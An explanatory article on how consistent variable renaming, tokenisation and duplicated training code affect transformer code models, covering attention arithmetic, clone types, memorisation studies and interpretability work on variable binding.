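# Variable names and duplicated code: how they affect transformer models of code

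## What does a code model read, and what counts as the same program?

A code model is a neural network trained on source code, the text programmers write to create software. Programmers use these models to complete lines, find bugs, translate programs between programming languages and, increasingly, build software from English descriptions. Almost all code models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for translating between human languages.

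Two habits of programmers make these models hard to judge. Programmers choose names freely, so a running sum can be called `total`, `s` or `banana` without changing how the program runs. Yet Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) found in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* that models often changed their answers about a program when only a name had changed. Programmers also copy a lot of code, so a test may include programs from the model's training data, which inflates the score.

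### From text to vectors

A transformer works on numbers, so a tokeniser must first cut a program's text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Compilers also cut code into tokens, but they follow the grammar of the language, so `x+1` always gives a name, an operator and a number (*TokDrift*; Li, Deng and Nie, 2025). The tokenisers of code models instead rely on how often characters appear together. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, counts all neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough.

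Code models split names into pieces mainly because of identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, functions, classes and parameters. Identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), and programmers keep inventing new ones. A vocabulary with one entry for each whole name would therefore grow with every project added to it. *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (2019) reports that the vocabularies of three large collections of code were about ten times the size of an English equivalent. A model that uses pieces of names can spell any name with a modest vocabulary.

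The drawback of subword tokenisers is that they split long names. Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give the example of `getUserDetails`, which may become `get`, `User` and `Details`. In *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*, they found that such tokenisers produce sequences about twice as long as a compiler's on a set of C and C++ programs. The splits don't always fall between words. Li and colleagues show `triangle_area` splitting into two pieces, but the same name in capitals splitting into three (`TRI`, `ANGLE` and `_AREA`). A common word such as `total` often has its own token, while a random string such as `eAJMfVcq` matches no frequent sequence and breaks into several fragments.

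Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers (512 in the original transformer) that training adjusts. The model looks up the embedding of every token in the input and combines it with information about the token's position. So `total` has the same embedding in every program, and `var1` has a different one. Nothing at this stage indicates when the two names serve the same purpose.

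A transformer mixes information between positions through an operation called attention. For each position, the model scores the other positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The vector for `total` in a function's last line can therefore take in information from the line that set `total` to zero. A small network then processes each position separately, and the two steps repeat through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its representation at that layer. Because the scores and the mixed vectors both depend on embeddings, changing a name can alter both what the model mixes and in what proportions.

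### How training works, and two families of model

Most of a code model's training needs no human labels. In this stage, called pre-training, software hides some tokens in existing code and adjusts the model's parameters (its learned numbers, including embeddings) so that the model gives the hidden tokens a higher probability. The two families of model that matter here differ in which tokens are hidden and in which directions attention can reach.

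*CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an encoder, a model in which every position can use the tokens to its left and right. During training, CodeBERT learned to predict the 15% of tokens that were hidden in 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation. It also learned to detect tokens that a simpler model had swapped in, using those functions and 6.4 million others without documentation. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters and outputs vectors, not text. To use it for a task such as deciding whether a function matches a search query, researchers attach a small classifier to the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, then train the classifier and CodeBERT together on labelled examples of that task. This second round of training is called fine-tuning.

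Today's well-known code models are generative. Each token attends only to earlier ones, and the model is trained to predict the next token. It then writes by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it. Many models also learn to fill a gap between a given beginning and end, which is necessary for completing code when the cursor is in the middle of a file. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the stages that now follow pre-training: fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers, and reinforcement learning, which steers the model with a reward signal such as whether the code passes its tests. The scale has also grown. Mellum 2 was pre-trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, with the share of code rising from 23% to 59% during pre-training (Pavlichenko, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model for coding agents,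 has 80 billion parameters, 640 times as many as CodeBERT, though it uses only 3 billion at a time (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*).

A figure measured on CodeBERT with a classifier therefore may not hold for a current generative model. A misleading name can make a classifier predict the wrong label. It can also make a generative model give a wrong answer, and the model can write the name into its answer.

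### One function under four names

The following Python function, a shortened relative of one that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use, adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0: total += n
    return total
```

The test `n % 2 == 0` is true when `n` is even. Given the list `[3, 4, 7, 10]`, the function returns 14. In output prediction, a model sees only the code and the list and must produce the 14.

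Here is the function again with a neutral, a random and a misleading name in place of `total`:

```python
def f(nums):
    var1 = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0: var1 += n
    return var1

def f(nums):
    eAJMfVcq = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0: eAJMfVcq += n
    return eAJMfVcq

def f(nums):
    maximum = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0: maximum += n
    return maximum
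```

All the versions return 14. Python needs a variable's name only to establish which places in the function refer to the same stored value. The standard interpreter gives each local variable a numbered slot before the function runs, then uses the slot instead of the name. Programs that inspect their own variable names are a rare exception. But a person skimming the last version might well answer 10, the largest number in the list. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) created misleading names of this sort, such as `compute_max` for a function that sums, along with neutral names, strings of look-alike characters and terms from unrelated fields such as medicine.

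### What makes a renaming safe

Renaming a variable preserves a program's behaviour only if the renaming is consistent, meaning it replaces every occurrence of the variable's name with a name not yet in use. If `total` becomes `var1` in the first four lines of `f` but the last line is still `return total`, Python stops with an error. If the new name is `n`, which the loop already uses, the program runs but gives a wrong result, because the loop overwrites the running sum at each step. The list above now yields 20. A new name can also clash with one of Python's built-in functions. For example, a function that ends by calling `sum` on a list breaks if someone renames the list to `sum`.

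Renaming a variable means changing every occurrence within its scope, the region of a program in which the name refers to that particular variable. Another function in the same file may have its own `total`, but that is a different variable, so renaming the one in `f` does not change it. Unlike renaming a local variable, renaming a parameter can require changes outside the function, because calls elsewhere may use the parameter's name, as in `f(nums=[3, 4])`.

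Logicians know consistent renaming as alpha-renaming. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, give the standard illustration from the lambda calculus, a formal language of functions: λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are the same function, "add one", whatever the letter. They also state precisely what it would mean for a model to respect this. Write *x* for the input, *M*(*x*) for the model's answer, and *r* for a renaming that swaps variable names and touches nothing else. The model has renaming invariance if

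*M*(*r*(*x*)) = *r*(*M*(*x*)).

When the answer contains no variable names, *r* leaves it unchanged, so the equation holds if the model gives the same answer for both versions, such as 14. When the answer does contain a name, that name has to change along with the program. For example, if the question is which variable in `f` holds the result, an invariant model outputs `total` for the first version and `var1` for the second, and it would be wrong to output `total` for both.

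Işık and Li measure a model's consistency under renaming with a score called alpha-covariance. They rename the input's variables in several ways, undo each renaming in the corresponding answer, and count the different answers that remain. With *n* versions and *u* different answers, the score is 1 − (*u* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Ten versions of `f` that produce three different answers give 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. The score measures only agreement, so a model that answered 10 every time would score a perfect 1. Their definition also treats each variable as a single token, but in ordinary code models, renaming `total` to `eAJMfVcq` usually lengthens the input and shifts everything after it.

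### What names are for

Names don't affect how the interpreter runs a program, but people rely on them heavily. *NatGen* (2022) describes two channels of information in code. The formal channel is the program's structure, which determines what the machine will do. The natural channel is the names and comments, which people use to understand what the program is for.

How much weight a model should give to names and to structure depends on the task. The structure of `f` completely determines its output, so if a model predicts different outputs for two consistently renamed versions given the same input, at least one prediction is wrong. Structure reveals less about intent. Multiplying hours by wages looks the same as multiplying widths by heights once the names are removed, so a vaguer summary is a reasonable response to having less evidence. Renaming invariance is therefore a clear standard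 for output prediction but a doubtful one for summaries.

### Copies and near-copies

Software engineers studied copied code long before anyone trained transformers on it. They call a pair of similar code fragments a clone. Svajlenko and Roy (2020) explain in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* that engineers agree on four types of clone.

| Type | What may differ | A clone of `f` |
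|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `f` with a comment above the loop |
| Type-2 | Also identifiers and literal values such as numbers | `f` with `var1` for `total` |
| Type-3 | Also whole statements, which someone has added, removed or changed | `f` with an extra line that skips negative numbers |
| Type-4 | The syntax altogether, while the function does the same or a similar job | A one-line body: `return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)` |

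A consistently renamed copy is a Type-2 clone. *Detecting Code Clones* (2016) gives nearly the same example, `sum = sum + 5` beside `total = total + 5`. But not every Type-2 clone is a consistently renamed copy. Changing the 2 in `f` to a 3 also produces a Type-2 clone, but it adds up multiples of three. Changing the last line to `return nums` produces another, since only an identifier differs, but the function then returns the whole list. The first two clone types are sharply defined, but Svajlenko and Roy note that researchers disagree about how similar two fragments must be to count as either of the other two.

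Work on training data mostly uses coarser terms. Exact duplicates have identical text, while near-duplicates are files or functions that are highly similar but not identical. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) equates its notion of duplication with Type-3 clones. It also cites a survey of 4.5 million projects on GitHub, the source of most code datasets, in which 70% of the code consisted of clones of files created earlier.

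### Training data, test data and memorisation

To measure how well a model handles new programs, researchers split their examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back during training. The measurement is valid only if the test programs are new to the model. A cross-set duplicate violates this condition because the same or nearly the same code appears in both sets.

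Pre-training can also cause the same problem. Hernández López and colleagues give the example of CodeBERT, which was pre-trained on about 6.4 million snippets and which a researcher might then fine-tune and test on a separate collection of about 92,000. Removing duplicates within the smaller collection does not help if the pre-training data contains copies of its test programs.

A model may score highly on such copies through memorisation, which means reproducing particular training examples instead of applying a general rule. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact reproduction of a training text from approximate reproduction, which allows small edits. Neither shows whether the model needed to train on the example to produce it. If a generative model receives the first three lines of `f` and supplies the other two, it may have stored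 some copy of the function, or it may have worked out the obvious ending. Under the counterfactual definition, a model has memorised an example if it reproduces it and an otherwise similar model, trained without that example, does not.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself affects how much memorization can be attributed to later training. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) prompted the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 with the openings of Python functions from a late stage of its training. It completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, but a version saved before that stage already completed 1.2%.

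The study then tested for what it calls functional memorisation, where the model reproduces what a training function does but writes it differently. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and counted them as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. Depending on the model and dataset, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed this test, escaped a check for similar text, and were not reproduced by the earlier model. Because the earlier model had already trained on some of the same code, these rates cover only what the later stage added. Renaming variables is one of the simplest ways a memorised function can escape a text comparison.

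## How does a new variable name change a transformer's output?

If `total` and `var1` are each a single token, renaming `total` to `var1` in `f` changes a transformer's input only at the three positions where the variable occurs. The model looks up a different embedding at those positions, and any later differences in its computation follow from that change by arithmetic. In the first layer, the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

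### One attention layer

Vaswani and colleagues build attention from three learned matrices, here called Q, K and V. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. Multiplying it by each matrix gives a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = Qxᵢ,  kᵢ = Kxᵢ,  vᵢ = Vxᵢ

Queries and keys determine how strongly positions mix, and values are the content that moves between them. The score of position j for position i is

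sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d keeps scores moderate, since dot products of long vectors tend to be large. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the weights aᵢⱼ, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

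In a generative model, the sums cover only position i and the positions before it. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and each head turns a vector of 512 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. Another matrix, O, combines the heads' outputs into vectors of 512 numbers, which the layer adds to its input.

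### Where the difference goes

Renaming a variable changes the input to a single head in the first layer only at the positions that hold the variable. At each of these positions, xⱼ becomes xⱼ + δ, where δ is the new name's embedding minus the old one's. This ignores normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size.

Suppose position i holds `return` and position j holds the variable. The query qᵢ stays the same, but the key becomes K(xⱼ + δ) = kⱼ + Kδ, so the score changes by qᵢ·Kδ/√d. For other combinations, the change comes from expanding (qᵢ + Qδ)·(kⱼ + Kδ), without Qδ if position i does not hold the variable and without Kδ if position j does not.

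| Where the variable stands | What changes | Change in the score sᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| At j only | The key | qᵢ·Kδ / √d |
| At i only | The query | Qδ·kⱼ / √d |
| At both i and j | Both | (qᵢ·Kδ + Qδ·kⱼ + Qδ·Kδ) / √d |
| At neither | Nothing | 0 |

When only keys change, the attention score of every occurrence of the variable changes by the same amount c, because qᵢ·Kδ does not depend on j. The occurrences keep their weights relative to one another, but if their combined share of the attention was A, it becomes Aeᶜ / (1 − A + Aeᶜ). The weights of all other tokens change to keep the total at 1, so a `%` sign can gain or lose weight even though its own score stays the same.

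When only the query changes, the score at position j changes by Qδ·kⱼ. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the attention weights change only if Qδ·kⱼ differs between positions.

The values change as well, from vⱼ to vⱼ + Vδ wherever the variable occurs. Writing a′ for the new weights and A′ for the variable's new share, the output becomes

o′ᵢ = oᵢ + Σⱼ (a′ᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ)vⱼ + A′Vδ

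The sum in the middle is old content mixed in new proportions, and A′Vδ is new content. The two can reinforce each other or cancel, so attention weights alone don't show how much a renaming matters. Saad and Sharma (2023) make the same point about CodeBERT in *Naturalness of Attention*, where a token can receive a high weight and still contribute almost nothing because its transformed vector is close to zero.

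At the variable's own positions, δ also passes directly to the next layer, because each layer adds its output to its input. This happens even if every attention head gives the variable a weight near zero.

### An invented example

Suppose an attention head at `return` attends to only two earlier tokens, `total` and `n`, with scores 2.0 and 1.0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the tokens' values are the single numbers +1 for `total` and −1 for `n`, the head outputs the weighted sum, 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462.

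Suppose renaming `total` gives it a new key that lowers its score to 0.5. The weights become 0.378 and 0.622, and the output becomes −0.245. The sign has flipped although neither value has changed. (A rename can leave the values unchanged because a matrix that reduces 512 numbers to 64 must map many different δ to zero.) If a later step in the model gave different answers for positive and negative numbers, its answer would change too.

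The numbers in this example are made up to produce a flip. If the score had dropped by 0.1 instead of 1.5, the output would have been 0.422, and probably nothing downstream would have changed. In a head with 64-number keys, √d is 8, so a drop of 1.5 requires qᵢ·Kδ to equal −12. The algebra shows that such a drop is possible, but not how often training produces matrices and embeddings that cause it, or whether the other heads would make up for it.

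Many real models rescale the input before attention, so δ has to be the difference between the rescaled embeddings. Some also use QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists this feature in Qwen3 and in a research model from November 2026. QK-Norm limits how far any name can raise or lower a score, and it means that the changes in the table no longer simply add up.

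After the first layer, each position that mixed in some of the variable's content has a vector that differs from the one it had under the old name. The difference varies by position, so there is no single δ to follow. Later layers may enlarge or shrink these differences. There is some sign of shrinking in one large model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Li and colleagues found that a name and its rewritten form had almost unrelated vectors at the input but much more similar ones in the middle layers.

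### When the new name splits into more pieces

So far both names have been single tokens. A name such as `eAJMfVcq` is split into several tokens, so several embeddings replace one and δ is undefined.

Each extra piece of a name takes a share of the attention. In the earlier example of a head with scores 2.0 and 1.0, if the new name has two pieces, each with the score and value that `total` had, their combined weight is 0.845, up from 0.731. The output rises from 0.462 to 0.689, even though the content is the same. A trained model may well learn to compensate, for instance by giving most of the weight to a name's last piece.

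A name with more tokens also moves everything that follows it. Suppose `eAJMfVcq` replaces a one-token name and the tokeniser splits it into four tokens. Each occurrence then adds three tokens, so `for`, which comes after one occurrence, moves by three positions, and `return`, which comes after two, moves by six. In general, if a name of *m* tokens replaces a one-token name, any token after *r* occurrences moves by *r*(*m* − 1) positions.

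The effect depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and the RoBERTa design that CodeBERT follows use absolute position embeddings. They learn a vector for each position and add it to the embedding of the token there. Every token after the variable's first occurrence then enters the first layer with a different vector, even if its text is unchanged, so in effect each one gets its own small δ.

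Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested how much models with such embeddings depend on absolute position. They gave English sentences position numbers that started at, for example, 101 instead of 1. GPT-2 and several other models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but RoBERTa did not. More than 70% of the sentences were most predictable to GPT-2 when they started at the usual position. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports a milder effect in GPT-2, whose most likely next word stayed the same under moderate shifts. The two findings are compatible, since a shift can make a sentence less predictable overall without changing which next word is most likely. Neither paper tested renaming. Both shifted the whole input and kept the distances between tokens the same, whereas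 a longer variable name moves only the later tokens, by a little, and increases some of the distances.

Most current models instead use rotary position embeddings, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, and adds nothing to the token's embedding. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, position then affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. Moving both tokens by the same amount therefore does not change their first-layer score. In `f`, the long name does not change the distance between `for` and `if`, because the variable does not occur between them. The distance from `for` to `return` grows by three, and the distance from the `nums` in the first line to `return` grows by six. So with rotary embeddings, the long name still disturbs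 scores, but only for pairs of tokens with the variable between them.

Li and colleagues tested whether the way a name is split into tokens matters in practice. They changed the style of names, which sometimes changed the split. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. For each model, Li and colleagues counted how often a correct answer became wrong or a wrong answer became correct.

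| Model | Answers that flipped, same pieces | Answers that flipped, different pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 8.13% | 11.21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.58% | 10.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.61% | 10.82% |

The gap is in the same direction in all three models, as one would expect if splitting mattered. Splitting may not explain the whole gap, though. A program with many long names is more likely to have at least one whose pieces change, and the models' answers on such programs may flip more easily for other reasons. A good share of answers also flipped where the pieces stayed the same.

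### When the model has to write the name

When a generative model completes `return` in the last line of `f`, renaming changes the correct answer as well as the input.

To choose the next token, the model computes the dot product of the final vector h at the current position with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the results into probabilities. The original transformer reuses its input embeddings as the output vectors, apart from a constant factor. In that case δ also affects the output directly, because the model gives `var1` a higher probability than `total` exactly when h·δ is positive. For the model to favour the correct name, h·δ must therefore be positive after the renaming, whereas it had to be negative before.

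An attention head can shift the output toward the new name by copying it. If the head gives the variable's earlier occurrences a total weight of A′, their new values add A′OVδ to the output, which favours the new name if δ·OVδ is positive. This is true for any name if OV multiplies every vector by a positive number *b*. But the model has to learn such a matrix in training, from only the names in its data.

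In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can fail to learn to copy symbols that were not in its training data. In their task, the input is one symbol and the correct output is the same symbol, with A, B and C in training and D in the test. They showed that as the number of embedding dimensions grows, the early steps of training stop helping with D. Each step adjusts OV only along the embeddings of symbols in the training data, and in a space with many dimensions the embedding of D is nearly at right angles to all of those. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024) found that a transformer with ordinary embeddings, trained on 10 million random strings, could not copy strings that contained new characters.

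These results point to a possible problem for code models but are weak grounds for predicting it, because the proof covers only one attention layer at the very start of training, and both results concern symbols that never occurred in training. Subword tokenisers mostly avoid that situation by splitting a new name into familiar pieces. The model still has to produce every piece in the right order, so if it gives each of four pieces a probability of 0.95, it gives the whole name a probability of only 0.81.

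### What an invariant network would have to compute

A network unaffected by variable names would have to use them only as the Python interpreter does, to tell which positions share a name. In `f`, the variables appear in the order `nums`, `total`, `n`, `nums`, `n`, `total`, `n`, `total`. Numbering each variable by its first appearance gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 2 for all four versions of the function. Tokens that aren't variable names, such as `return` and `%`, stay as they are.

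Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a matrix to record which positions hold the same token. Let X have one row per position, with a 1 in the column for that position's token and 0 everywhere else. Then entry (i, j) of XXᵀ is 1 if positions i and j hold the same token and 0 otherwise. Consistent renaming moves 1s in X to other columns but doesn't change XXᵀ.

If the matrices Q, K and V removed all differences between names, so that Qδ, Kδ and Vδ were all zero, the head could not distinguish `total` from `n` within one program, and `f` makes no sense if those are the same variable. Işık and Li describe this as a trade-off built into ordinary embeddings, which have to encode which name is which, even though any reliance on that information undermines invariance.

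An attention head can still match occurrences of a variable almost regardless of its name. Suppose the head's scores come from comparing embeddings directly, so that qᵢ·kⱼ = *a* xᵢ·xⱼ for some positive number *a*, ignoring position. Two occurrences of a variable with embedding e then have a score of *a*|e|²/√d, where |e| is the embedding's length. After a renaming to e′, the three terms in the table's "both" row add up to *a*(|e′|² − |e|²)/√d. This sum is zero if the two embeddings are equally long, even though each term may be large. If the embeddings of different tokens are also nearly at right angles, the variable's scores with all other tokens are close to zero under either name.

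Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained transformers on tiny programs that set one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then print one of them. They tested the models with names that had not occurred in training. The models learned to use the relations between names, but they needed a surprisingly large number of examples for such an easy task. The paper also proves that a simplified transformer learns to do this if the data is plentiful and diverse. Its bound on the error has one part that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is large only if no single name appears in a large share of the examples. If one name appears in half of them, ρ is at most 2, and more data of the same kind won't reduce the second part.

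Programmers reuse a few names, such as `i` and `result`, for particular jobs. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token in programs as people wrote them, and `total` is good evidence that `+=` may be coming. Pre-training doesn't compare a program with its renamed copy or penalise the model for treating them differently. *Renamer*, by Ankner, Renda and Carbin, found that ordinary transformers' outputs still depended on variable names even when the models were trained on tasks in which the names carry no information.

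## What do code models record internally about variables?

Anyone with a model's parameters can read every vector and attention weight it computes for a program, but it is hard to tell which of these numbers affect the answer. Researchers first studied attention weights, which are the easiest to read, and later studied the vectors and ran experiments that alter a model while it runs.

### What attention weights show

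In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained BERT, an encoder designed for English, from scratch on about 165,000 Java functions. They measured how much attention each type of token received in functions the model had not seen. Identifiers received the most attention, roughly 30% to 45%, in every layer except the last. Separators such as semicolons and brackets came second, and data types such as `int` received the least.

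Identifiers and separators are also the most frequent tokens in Java, which may explain the result, as Sharma and Fard note. A second test gives better evidence that identifiers matter. Researchers normally detect clones using the vector of the special marker at the start of the input. Sharma and Fard instead used a weighted sum of the identifiers' vectors, which raised CodeBERT's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1, lowered by both missed clones and false alarms) from 0.63 to 0.76.

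A high attention weight on a near-zero vector adds almost nothing, so Saad and Sharma also measured the length of the weighted vectors in CodeBERT. The special markers had the highest average weights but contributed less than identifiers. An attention head with little relevant input can put its weight on these markers with almost no effect. The length of the weighted vectors also matched program structure better than the weights alone in most layers. In layer 2, up to 83.4% of the token pairs it linked strongly had the same parent in the program's syntax tree, which shows how the program's parts nest. The figure for weights alone was 54.8%.

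Studies of attention in code models usually count two tokens as linked if the attention weight between them exceeds 0.3. Anand, Verma and colleagues found in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) that this threshold discards more than 99.5% of the weights. The heads that score best under it mostly link each token to the next one. They score well because neighbouring tokens nearly always belong to the same piece of syntax, but they miss most of the code's structure. A threshold of 0.05 gave the best balance between finding real links and avoiding false ones.

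With the lower threshold, the best head in a layer captured 30–40% of the syntactic links in Python functions and about half of the data-flow links, which connect a variable to the variables its value comes from. The heads did worst on links between syntax tokens and identifiers. In the condition `if ignore is None`, for example, CodeBERT's best head in one layer linked `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`.

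The representations had a similar gap between identifier pairs and keyword-identifier pairs. Anand and colleagues grouped pairs of tokens by their last-layer vectors and checked whether the groups matched the tokens' real relations in the code. Accuracy was 84% to 94% for pairs of identifiers with a data-flow link. For the syntax-tree distance between a keyword and an identifier, accuracy was only 41% to 73% when the two were three to six steps apart. The groups also showed that the models did not encode these relations linearly, so a simple linear probe could miss them.

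Anand and colleagues conclude that such models cannot properly follow a program's flow, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. They judged each layer by its best attention head, so links spread over several heads did not count. `if` also doesn't have to attend to `ignore` directly, since a later token can collect information from both. The larger models, with up to 3.7 billion parameters, scored worse on these measures although they write better code. Anand and colleagues attribute that to memorisation, but larger models may store the same information in ways the measures don't detect.

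### Restoring a hidden operator

Another way to test whether a model connects operators with variables is to hide an operator and have the model predict it. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this for Java comparisons in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, using two equivalent versions of each program. In one test, they swapped the branches of an `if` statement and negated its condition, so code that returned true when `a == b` and false otherwise now returned false when `a != b` and true otherwise. In the other, they swapped the two sides of the comparison, so `low <= high` became `high >= low`. A model that merely prefers common operators will get one of the two versions wrong.

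They also repeated both tests after consistently renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on. The table gives the share of programs for which the model restored the operator in both versions. GraphCodeBERT is related to CodeBERT but was also trained on data flow, and RoBERTa is a model of English.

| Model | Branches swapped | Same, neutral names | Sides swapped | Same, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
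| GraphCodeBERT | 65.2% | 64.6% | about 90% | 86.1% |
| CodeBERT | 59.0% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

Renaming lowered the code models' scores by less than one percentage point in the first test and by about four or five in the second. Copying from the training data cannot explain all of the models' success. In 55% of the branch-swap programs, neither version of the condition occurred in the training data, yet GraphCodeBERT restored both operators in 53% of those programs.

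These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail to connect operators with the variables around them. GraphCodeBERT was one of the models in the critical study, and to choose between `<=` and `>=` it must account for which variable is on which side. The test is narrow, though, because the models chose from only six operators and still had method and field names as hints.

### Following a value from name to name

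To see how a transformer looks up a variable's value, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small one (12 layers, 37.8 million parameters) on nothing but assignments. A shortened program looks like this:

```
c = 7
m = 2
t = c
w = t
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `w`, which is 7. The model can find this by tracing `w` to `t` to `c`. The programs in the experiment had 16 assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractions. After training, the model gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of new programs.

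Wu and colleagues then located the value inside the network by activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the original program. In the second, it processes a copy in which the 7 is replaced by, say, a 4, and the researchers save the vectors. In the third, it processes the original again, but with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the second run. If the answer changes to 4, that vector was enough to carry the value. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

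Patching one head at a time revealed which heads move the value along the chain. Two heads, in layers 6 and 7, handle the first step, which in this example moves the 7 to the `c` in `t = c`. Three heads, in layers 7, 8 and 9, are mainly responsible for the second and third steps. The one in layer 8 takes part in both, which suggests that the model represents a value in much the same way at each step. Three heads in the final group of layers then move the value to the position where the model answers.

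The network also stores variables' names and values separately, and it uses a name to find the matching value. In the vectors entering layer 6, Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that indicate a number and 26 that indicate a variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for swapping only the name directions.

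*Assign and Add* (2026) shows how the lookup can work in another small transformer, which adds the values of variables. In the first layer, each assigned number receives a transformed copy of its variable's embedding, and the equals sign at the end of the sum receives copies for the variables to be added. The second layer compares the two sets of copies and gives a high score when both copies come from the same variable, so the model only has to detect that two names match.

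Both networks learned from artificial programs whose variable names give no hint about values. Their results show that a transformer can learn to use names purely as labels, but not that it will do so when it trains on human code, where a name like `total` is a useful clue to the variable's value.

Even Wu and colleagues' network kept a shortcut it learned early in training, which was to answer with the number on the first line. That number is often right because long chains tend to start there, and the chain-following heads override the shortcut only when necessary. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line but stayed high when it was further down.

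### Labels and meanings in larger models

Large models trained on ordinary code also have attention heads that link the uses of a variable. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) identified such heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the same heads were active across several programming languages. Disabling the top eight made the models much worse at filling in a missing variable, while disabling eight random heads did little harm.

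The effect of a name's meaning can also be traced through the layers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a name or comment either fits the code or contradicts it, for instance by mentioning odd numbers where the code selects even ones. In four such models, they copied vectors from a model's run on one version into its run on another. In early layers, the vectors at the changed words had the most influence on the predicted output. In middle layers, the most influential vectors were at a few tokens between those words and the end of the prompt, and in late layers they were at the end of the prompt.

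A misleading word therefore begins to influence the answer before the network's final steps. Its influence passes through a fairly small part of the network, and the same models can also link variables by label. The experiment cannot show how common such conflicts are, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only examples that misled at least one of the models.

### Eleven roles for a variable

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models record a variable's purpose, as distinct from its value. They used eleven variable roles from Jorma Sajaniemi's work on the psychology of programming, which defines each role by how the variable's value changes rather than by the variable's name.

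| Role | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stepper | Takes a predictable series of values | `i` in `for i in range(10)` |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `n` in `for n in nums` |
| Follower | Tracks another changing variable | `prev = node`, before `node` moves on |
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | `limit = 4` |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value | `line = read()`, in a loop |
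| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | `best = max(best, n)` |
| Gatherer | Accumulates values | `total += n` |
| One-way flag | Switches once between two values | `found = True`, after starting as false |
| Container | Gains or loses elements | `queue.append(n)` |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements | `items.sort()` |
| Temporary | Holds something briefly | `tmp`, while two values swap places |

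The variable `total` in `f` is a gatherer under all four of its names, including `maximum`, which suggests a most-wanted holder.

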